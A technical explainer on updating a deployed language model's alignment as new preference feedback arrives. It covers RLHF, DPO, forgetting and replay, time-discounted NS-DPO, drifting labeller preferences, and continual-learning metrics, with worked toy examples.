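# Updating a language model's alignment as new feedback arrives, without full retraining

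## How preference training works and why an update can undo it

Continual alignment means updating the behaviour of a language model already in use as new human feedback arrives. Developers align a model by training it on people's judgments about which answers are better. New judgments keep arriving after release, as regulations change, norms shift and testers discover new failures. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes the standard training procedure as a single pass over a fixed dataset, with no way to take in later feedback except by running the whole pipeline again. Training on the new feedback alone takes much less computation, but it can undo part of what the model learned before. This happens partly because of the mathematics of preference training and partly because of the way neural networks store what they learn.

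### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

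Pre-training on internet text produces a model that continues documents plausibly but falls short of answering questions well. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The good response is a polite apology that proposes a new deadline.

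Next, a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the student's case, the losing response might be advice to say only "I was busy." Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

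$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin flip, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a picture of a slightly erratic judge, who perceives each response's true reward plus some random noise and picks whichever total is larger. (The noise has to follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, for the formula to come out exactly.)

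The reward model is a neural network that fits these hidden rewards. It is often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Only differences enter this loss. Adding 10 points to every response to a given prompt would change nothing.

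### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward, at a price for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, measures how far the trained policy is from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers typically optimise this objective with proximal policy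 optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the model, scores them and shifts their probabilities in small steps.

The objective also has an exact solution. For any prompt, a little algebra turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The term with $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. In words: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that everything adds to one.

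Suppose there are only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference, and the probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

A real prompt has far more than three possible responses, and the sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, runs over all of them. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{102}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. The reward model would have to score each one, which makes the sum impossible to compute in practice. Sampling can estimate it, but Rafailov and colleagues say even that takes a lot of computation. The formula for $\pi^*$ therefore defines the target exactly but gives no direct way to reach it.

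### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to make $Z$ disappear. Take logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

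$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each step raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. The step is large when the policy's implied rewards, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, rank the two responses backwards, and it shrinks as the ranking becomes correct. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

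### When feedback arrives in sequence

Everything so far assumes one dataset. In the continual setting, as Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, formalise it, preference datasets $D_1, D_2, \dots$ arrive in order, each with its own hidden reward $r_t$. The starting policy $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned model. Each later policy $\pi_t$ starts from $\pi_{t-1}$, which also serves as the reference, so the target at step $t$ is

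$$\pi_t^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$$

What the developer ultimately wants is a single policy that lies close to all the targets so far, each on its own prompts:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_i^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The trouble is that by step $t$ most of the earlier data is generally out of reach.

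If each update reached its optimum on every prompt, the policy after two updates would be proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$, so the old reward would still count in full. On any prompt where $r_2$ rates all responses equally, the second update would change nothing. Actual training differs because the reward term and the KL penalty are both averages over the prompts in $D_2$. If an old prompt is missing from $D_2$, it is not in the objective, so the penalty does not keep the model's answer to it from changing.

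Feedback can be new in different ways. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, speak of task-incremental learning when a system must learn distinct tasks and it is always clear which one it faces, like a musician taking up a second instrument. In domain-incremental learning the job stays the same while the circumstances change, as with driving in different weather. (Their remaining type, learning to tell apart a growing number of categories, belongs to classification and has little bearing here.)

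Zhang and colleagues built a task-incremental and a domain-incremental benchmark for language models. In the task-incremental benchmark, the model first learns to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The domain-incremental benchmark uses the Stanford Human Preferences data, which covers 18 domains with different human preferences. They split the domains into three groups of six, and the model trains on each group in turn.

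If the task is always known, a developer can keep separate components for separate tasks, such as one LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights, trained instead of the whole model) for summaries and another for reviews. Van de Ven and colleagues note that using a completely separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely. Separate components work across domains only if something first identifies the domain. A general-purpose assistant is probably closer to this harder case, since its users do not label their prompts.

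### How new pairs change old answers

A toy model that can only answer or refuse a prompt illustrates the mechanism. It has one weight for each of four prompt features: the word "kill" and the topics of software, animals and cooking. The probability of answering is $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the weights for the features present. Earlier training has left the weights for software and cooking at 2 and the other two at 0.

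Now a single new preference pair arrives, in which refusing to answer "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" is preferred to answering it. Training uses DPO with $\beta=1$ and a learning rate of 1. The table gives the probability of answering, and its last column is for a remedy described later.

| Prompt | Before | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 5 steps, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour's dog? | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
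| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| How do I boil an egg? | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The first step lowers both weights that the dog prompt uses, "kill" and animals, by 0.5. The Python prompt uses one of those weights, so its score falls by half as much as the dog prompt's. After five steps, the model refuses the Python prompt, a harmless programming question, nearly a third of the time, up from 12%, although no one gave feedback against answering it. The egg prompt shares no weights with the dog prompt, so its score does not change.

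Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the general version. After one small gradient step on an example $(x_u,y_u)$, the log-probabilities for another input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current prediction on the training example and the desired one. $\mathcal{K}$ compares how the outputs for the two inputs depend on the parameters, and does the job that shared features do in the toy. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts for the fact that probabilities must add to one. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Ren found that one step of training on an image of a 4 made the network more inclined to read a 9 as a 4, and left its reading of a 0 almost unchanged.

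The formula is harder to apply to language models because each token of a response depends on the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this problem by applying the formula only to the first token of the response.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured such side effects in a full-sized model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, through a LoRA adapter, on up to 9,000 pairs that favoured harmless responses, then tested it on pairs about helpfulness. They scored it by the share of test pairs on which training moved the model towards the better response, so 50% is neutral. The helpfulness score fell to 38.1%. When they trained on helpfulness alone, the harmlessness score fell to 41.1%. The two sets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts.

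Side effects can also be welcome. On another dataset, training on instruction-following alone raised the score for honesty to 84.3%.

In the toy example, good behaviour on the dog prompt and good behaviour on the Python prompt require opposite changes to the "kill" weight, which may be misleading. Bhandari and colleagues looked for such opposition by comparing the gradients of a new objective with those of the old one, and found them almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. They conclude that direct conflict is probably not the main cause, and suspect indirect drift of the parameters or differences in the strength of the training signals. The evidence is fairly thin, resting on five to eight measurements per run, over adapter weights only. The measurements also come from the second stage of training, whereas the falls to 38.1% and 41.1% happened in the first. An average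 near zero is also consistent with some pairs conflicting sharply and others helping.

### Forgetting, retention and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is a network's rapid loss of earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. In one example, Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on their three tasks in order, trained another on all three mixed together, and had automatic scorers rate the responses from 0 to 1. After training, the sequential model scored 0.772 on question answering, the first task, and the mixed model scored 0.825. Their scores for summaries were close, at 0.771 and 0.781 respectively.

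Forgetting can't explain the whole shortfall, though. The review task came last, so no later training could have erased it, yet it scored 0.580 with sequential training and 0.641 with training on the mixture. Across the three groups of domains, the gaps were smaller and shrank from the oldest group to the newest (0.025, 0.011 and 0.005). Forgetting would produce this order, but the largest of these three gaps is no bigger than the reported uncertainty on the scores.

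Preventing forgetting is easy if nothing else matters: stop training. The difficulty is to learn the new preferences at the same time. Chen and colleagues express the compromise as a loss with a term for the new preferences and a retention term that ties the policy to its earlier versions. In its simplest form,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t})$$

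With $\lambda=0$, the model trains on the new data with nothing to preserve what it learned from the old. With a very large $\lambda$, the model barely changes. Methods differ mainly in what they use for $\mathcal{R}$, and some penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Iterated RLHF instead retrains on old and new feedback together, which takes more compute.

Replay approximates that full retraining with less computation. The developer keeps a small sample $R_i$ of each old dataset $D_i$ and mixes it into the new training data, so that old prompts appear in the objective again. Zhang and colleagues kept 5% of the earlier examples when they added replay to existing methods such as DPO. In the toy model, replay means adding one old pair to every step, with answering preferred for the Python prompt. The pushes on the "kill" weight then cancel, and the model learns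 to tell the two prompts apart by their other features. After five steps it answers the Python question 97% of the time. It also still answers the dog question 17% of the time, compared with 9% after training without replay. Replay preserves the old behavior but slows learning of the new one, so closing that gap would take more steps.

Replay helps only when the stored examples resemble the behavior at risk; replaying the egg prompt would not have helped with the Python one. It also requires keeping old data, which takes storage and, as Chen and colleagues note, raises privacy problems when the examples are real. Some systems avoid keeping old examples by training a generative model to produce substitutes.

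Replay can also do harm. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, where a behaviour people still want gets worse, from alignment conflict, where two norms cannot both hold. If a regulator has ruled that last year's preferred answer is now unacceptable, replaying that answer trains the model back towards it.

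## Choosing between full retraining, an incremental update and discounting old feedback

New feedback can add to what people want from a model or overturn it. A new domain or task adds to it, and so does a new objective, such as keeping people's names out of summaries of forum posts. The earlier judgments remain valid in these cases, so an update should preserve what the model learned from them. But if, for example, labellers who used to prefer long summaries now prefer short ones of the same posts, the update succeeds only if the model stops writing long summaries.

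Feedback that adds an objective can look like a reversal of earlier preferences, because both can change which response people prefer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture of both sets learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, so the older judgments were worth keeping.

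A reversal in feedback needs different treatment, as the formula for the optimal policy shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one long and one short, which the starting policy makes equally probable, and $\beta=1$. The old feedback gives the long response a reward 2 points higher, so the first update raises its probability to 88%. The new feedback then gives the short response a reward 2 points higher. Because the second update uses the result of the first as its reference policy, the two rewards cancel and each response returns to 50%. Training the starting policy on the new feedback alone would have raised the short response to 88%.

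Pooling the data does not solve this, because with equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the reward model learns to score both responses the same. A retention term makes the problem worse by pulling the policy back towards the long response.

Research on continual alignment has mostly overlooked new feedback that contradicts old feedback. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) motivates its reinforcement-learning method with the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policy and public opinion changed from one stage to the next and some advice that had been correct became wrong. However, its experiment uses human judgments of Reddit summaries, first of posts about relationships and then of posts in 28 other categories such as books, travel and cooking. The second set of judgments doesn't contradict the first. The method aims to maximise the sum of the rewards from every task so far. Its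 derivation assumes that the new reward model scores old prompts about the same as the old one did, which would be false if a pandemic rule were reversed.

The experiment can therefore show how well CPPO retains old preferences, which is a reason to consider it for a new domain but not for pandemic advice, where strong retention could be a fault. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that most current methods address only forgetting, and they found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment with conflicting norms.

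### Retraining on everything

When the old feedback is still valid, the most direct approach is to keep all of it and train again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this with 52-billion-parameter models and called it iterated online RLHF. In each round, they deployed their best current policies to crowdworkers, who chatted with them and chose between two responses at each turn. They added the new comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. Although "online" usually means that training continues on the same model, they trained a new one every round.

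By the end they had three batches of comparisons:

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | The succession of RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues collected new feedback to improve the reward model, which was useful even if people's preferences hadn't changed. Early reward models had been trained on few very good responses and scored them unreliably, yet these are the responses that a policy trained for high scores produces. Each new policy supplied more of them for people to compare. These comparisons were harder, and the final reward model correctly predicted 67% of held-out choices in the online batch, compared with 74% in the base batch. RLHF also tends to make a policy's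 responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the new data diverse.

To check whether the fresh data itself helped, they trained one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons for helpfulness and another on an even mixture of the three batches, with the same total size and settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons on the latest policy's responses, but it doesn't test whether weekly retraining beats an incremental update on the same data.

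Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of repeating RLHF over four rounds, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Training each round's reward model on all the data so far worked far better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample from every batch. For most variants, the gains shrank after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was robust, whereas policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-training on a flawed reward model. The simulated labeller had the same preferences in every round, so keeping all the data may not remain the better choice if preferences reverse.

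Large companies can afford to repeat the process. For Llama 2, Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chat models between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. Each cycle included new reward models, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests.

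### When full retraining stops being practical

Iterated RLHF remains the better choice when the old feedback is available and still valid, and updates are infrequent enough for the developer's compute budget. Each round takes more computation than the last. If all batches are the same size, the reward model trains on one batch in the first round and ten in the tenth, for a total of 55 over the ten rounds. Training on each batch once, as it arrives, would take 10. The policy needs retraining as well. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, calls the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

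Part of that expense is unavoidable because people have to label the new comparisons whichever training method the developer uses. An incremental update saves computation, which matters much more to a developer who updates daily than to one who updates quarterly.

Full retraining may be impossible when the original training data is lost or restricted. Zhang, Lei and colleagues give the example of developers who adapt an open model such as Vicuna to a special field, such as games, without access to its original training data. Privacy rules can also block access. In these cases, the main option is an incremental update with a retention term, and developers can add replay if they are allowed to keep a small sample of the data.

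### Discounting old feedback

When preferences reverse, the old votes need to count for less. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct an outdated reward. The bluntest remedy is a cut-off date. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), when Meta trained the image-understanding part of Llama 3 with DPO, it kept only recent batches of preference data and dropped those from models too unlike the current one. Meta was concerned about outdated responses rather than outdated opinions. A cut-off works the same way for both, but it also discards old feedback that is still valid.

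Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed a gradual version called non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. They begin by letting the hidden reward in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t)-r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The data come from periods $1$ to $T-1$, and the aim is a policy that suits the preferences of the present period, $T$. The DPO derivation goes through as before with $r(x,y,T)$ as the reward, and the partition function still cancels. The trouble is that older comparisons reflect earlier rewards. NS-DPO therefore gives each comparison a weight that shrinks with its age:

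$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the period in which someone made the comparison, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest period has weight 1. Lowering $\gamma$ makes training depend more on the latest data, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the loss approaches that of ordinary DPO. The weight multiplies each comparison's gradient, so the method takes no more computation per step than DPO.

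With ten periods of data, the weights are:

| Age in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 6.51 |
| γ = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

Suppose the data covers ten periods with the same number of votes on a preference in each, and people reversed that preference three periods ago. Without discounting, the new votes make up 30% of the total. With $\gamma=0.9$ their share is 2.71 out of 6.51, or 42%, so the trained model would still follow the old preference. With $\gamma=0.7$ their share is 68%, so the model would follow the new one, but training would have the equivalent of only about three periods of data.

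Son and colleagues derive a value for $\gamma$ from the amount of drift:

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

$B_T$ is an upper limit on the total distance the best policy's parameters move over the whole period, and $d$ is the number of parameters. More drift means a smaller $\gamma$. The drift may be gradual or come in a single jump, as long as the total stays within the limit.

The guarantee for this formula assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that it scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the features and weights are bounded. It also assumes that the developer knows $B_T$, that the reference policy's responses vary enough to cover every direction in the feature space, and that the number of comparisons in each period stays within fixed limits. The policy's shortfall in expected reward is then, with high probability, at most of the order of $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$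 for $n$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed amount of drift, halving that bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods that assume stable preferences. A full language model is not log-linear and $B_T$ is unknown, so in practice developers have to tune $\gamma$.

### How well discounting worked

The first experiment used an artificial problem with eight parameters and 100 periods of 20 comparisons each. The true preferences shifted gradually during the middle third of the periods and stayed fixed before and after. NS-DPO predicted over 80% of current preferences correctly for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the formula's value of about 0.94. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent periods, could do about as well but trained more slowly and was more sensitive to its setting.

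Son and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b-chat with LoRA adapters on three datasets with simulated drift over 100 periods. They scored each model by how often its implied reward was higher for the currently preferred of two responses. One dataset used survey opinions that shifted gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian views. NS-DPO with $\gamma=0.95$ scored above 60%, and ordinary DPO scored around 55%. Adding the date to the prompt, so that DPO could in principle learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

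Sudden reversals produced larger gaps between the two methods. In the second dataset, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and a different one labelled those after it. Ordinary DPO did worst when the change came late and nearly all the preferences flipped, because most of its training data still reflected the old preferences. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points, and much of that lead is due to its weighting. With the change after period 80 and $\gamma=0.95$, the new comparisons are 20% of the data but have about 65% of the weight. The two methods scored about the same when no more than 70% of the preferences flipped, including when none did.

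In the third dataset, the reward changed from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO led by over 10 points when the change was gradual. When the change was sudden, the experimenters calculated $\gamma$ from its date, so that earlier comparisons had a weight of about 1% or less. This calculation requires knowing when the change happened, which a developer will know for a new regulation but probably not for a shift in public opinion.

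These results make a reasonable case for discounting old feedback when preferences have changed broadly. They are less informative about the more common situation in which only a few preferences change. On the two datasets with sudden changes, the experimenters assigned comparisons to periods at random, so each period covered much the same range of topics. In real feedback, the mix of topics varies more over time. Bai and colleagues' last batch, for example, contained no harmlessness comparisons. If their three batches were treated as three periods with $\gamma=0.5$, harmlessness comparisons' share of the training weight would fall from 27% to 16%, although nobody had changed their mind about harmlessness. One fix would be to discount only old feedback on topics where preferences have changed.

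NS-DPO also requires the old comparisons, with their dates, and a training run over all of them. It handles outdated feedback but doesn't help when the old comparisons have been lost. Son and colleagues leave extending it to data that arrives in sequence for future work.

### Deciding whether preferences have really changed

Discounting assumes that the latest answer is the best guide to what people want. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such answers are. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons twice. On average, the 404 participants in the analysis changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often on the difficult ones.

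A preference model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable both in their answers and in the factors they seemed to weigh than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have settled on a view or become tired, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which.

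Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting when a change is legitimate and noise-robust training when it is random. If the variation is random, discounting old feedback throws away data that would help average it out. As a simple check based on their study design, developers could ask labellers the same question twice in one session and again weeks later. If labellers contradict themselves about as often within a session as across sessions, there is little sign of a real change. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary cases over days, so the results can't show how fast preferences about chatbots drift over years.

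Ratings can also mislead because of when they are collected. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people's ratings during a conversation may miss what they would think after acting on the response. If someone liked career advice in March and regretted it in June, what they wanted may not have changed. Discounting older ratings would not help here, because people have had the least time to act on the responses they rated most recently and see the results.

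The model may also shape the feedback that it later learns from. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated users whose personal assistants track their values with a moving average:

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$$

$V_t$ is the user's current values and $M_t$ is the assistant's estimate of them. This is exponential discounting again, with $\gamma=1-\lambda$. If values move at a steady pace, the estimate settles $1/\lambda$ periods behind them, so $\lambda=0.1$ means a lag of ten periods. In the simulation, the assistant also pulls the user towards its outdated estimate. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so the two can stay close while both lag behind a changing society. Tomašev and colleagues call the wider risk value lock-in. The model is theoretical, but if real assistants have this effect, new feedback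 will understate how far people's views would otherwise have moved.

When only one rule has changed, reweighting the entire dataset is excessive. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a more selective method. It identifies the training examples behind a bad response and partly undoes their effect on the reward model by taking gradient steps in the opposite direction. It then fine-tunes the policy on the affected prompts while limiting changes to its behavior on other prompts. The developer still needs the old examples, as well as new comparisons to teach the replacement rule.

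| Situation | Suggested update | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New domain, task or objective; old data available and retraining affordable | Iterated RLHF on all the data | Cost grows each round |
| New domain, task or objective; old data unavailable or retraining too costly | Incremental update with a retention term, plus replay if some data can be kept | Forgetting |
| Broad drift or reversal; dated old data available | NS-DPO, ideally with discounting by topic | Fading feedback that still holds |
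| One known rule reversed; old data available | Remove or relabel the conflicting pairs and retrain, or unlearn them | Side effects on related prompts |
| Reversal; old data unavailable | Train on the new data, with retention only on unaffected prompts | The old preference persists in the reference policy |
| Labellers inconsistent, with no clear trend | Noise-robust training and repeated questions | Mistaking a real change for noise |

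## Deciding what to measure before training starts

A developer can only see what an update has damaged by comparing scores from before and after it. The tests therefore have to exist before training starts, with held-out prompts for every task or domain where earlier feedback still applies. If people have reversed a preference, the developer should reverse the matching test labels too. Otherwise a model that correctly follows the new preference will seem to have forgotten something.

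### Four numbers from one score table

Researchers usually put the scores in a table, writing $a_{k,j}$ for the score on task $j$ after training on task $k$. Here is an invented example with three tasks and scores from 0 to 1:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.74 | 0.78 | |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, give four common summaries of such a table. Average accuracy is the mean of the latest row, and average incremental accuracy is the mean of the average accuracies so far:

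$$\mathrm{AA}_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{k,j},\qquad \mathrm{AIA}_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{AA}_i$$

The three rows average 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. Average accuracy is now 0.71, the average of the last row. Average incremental accuracy, the mean of all three row averages, is 0.757, and it matters if people used every version of the model.

The other two summaries measure retention. Backward transfer compares each old task's current score with its score just after the model learned it. The forgetting measure compares the current score with the best earlier one:

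$$\mathrm{BWT}_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(a_{k,j}-a_{j,j}\big),\qquad \mathrm{FM}_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{j\le i<k}a_{i,j}-a_{k,j}\Big)$$

Task 1 has lost 0.10 and task 2 has lost 0.01, so backward transfer is −0.055 and the forgetting measure is 0.055. The two match in size because each old task scored highest straight after its own training. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the forgetting measure, gives an example where they differ. If a task's score goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5, it has lost 0.3 by the forgetting measure but only 0.2 by backward transfer, which doesn't count the rise to 0.8.

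Papers also use the name "backward transfer" for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious code, averages the losses over every stage, not just the last. For the table above, this gives −0.057, close to the usual formula's −0.055. But if task 1 had dropped to 0.50 after task 2 and then recovered to 0.70, the *FreeMOCA* formula would give −0.137, while the usual result would not change.

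Small differences may also be noise. If each score comes from 500 prompts marked right or wrong, a score near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.019, so the loss of 0.01 on task 2 could easily be chance.

### A model that learns little has little to forget

Suppose another model scores 0.60, 0.61 and 0.56 on the three tasks just after training on each, and those scores don't change later. Its backward transfer and forgetting measure are zero, both better than the first model's, but its average accuracy is only 0.59.

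Real experiments produce the same pattern. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), the paper that introduced backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. One baseline gave every task its own small network, so later training could not affect earlier tasks. With five passes over the data, it had zero backward transfer and an average accuracy of 0.67. Their method, which uses stored examples to block updates that would increase the loss on old tasks, had slightly worse backward transfer, at −0.02, but an average accuracy of 0.89.

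Zhang and colleagues found a milder case with language models in a March 2024 version of their study. DER++, which replays old examples along with the model's earlier outputs on them, forgot less than DPO with replay (backward transfer of −0.017 versus −0.026) but had lower average accuracy (0.831 versus 0.848).

A retention score therefore needs a learning score next to it. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports average learning accuracy (LA), the mean of the scores on each task just after training on it. In the invented table this is (0.80 + 0.78 + 0.66)/3 = 0.747. A line of algebra connects it to the other measures:

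$$\mathrm{AA}_k=\mathrm{LA}_k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{BWT}_k$$

For the first model, 0.747 − 0.037 = 0.71. The second model has nothing to subtract, but it starts from 0.59.

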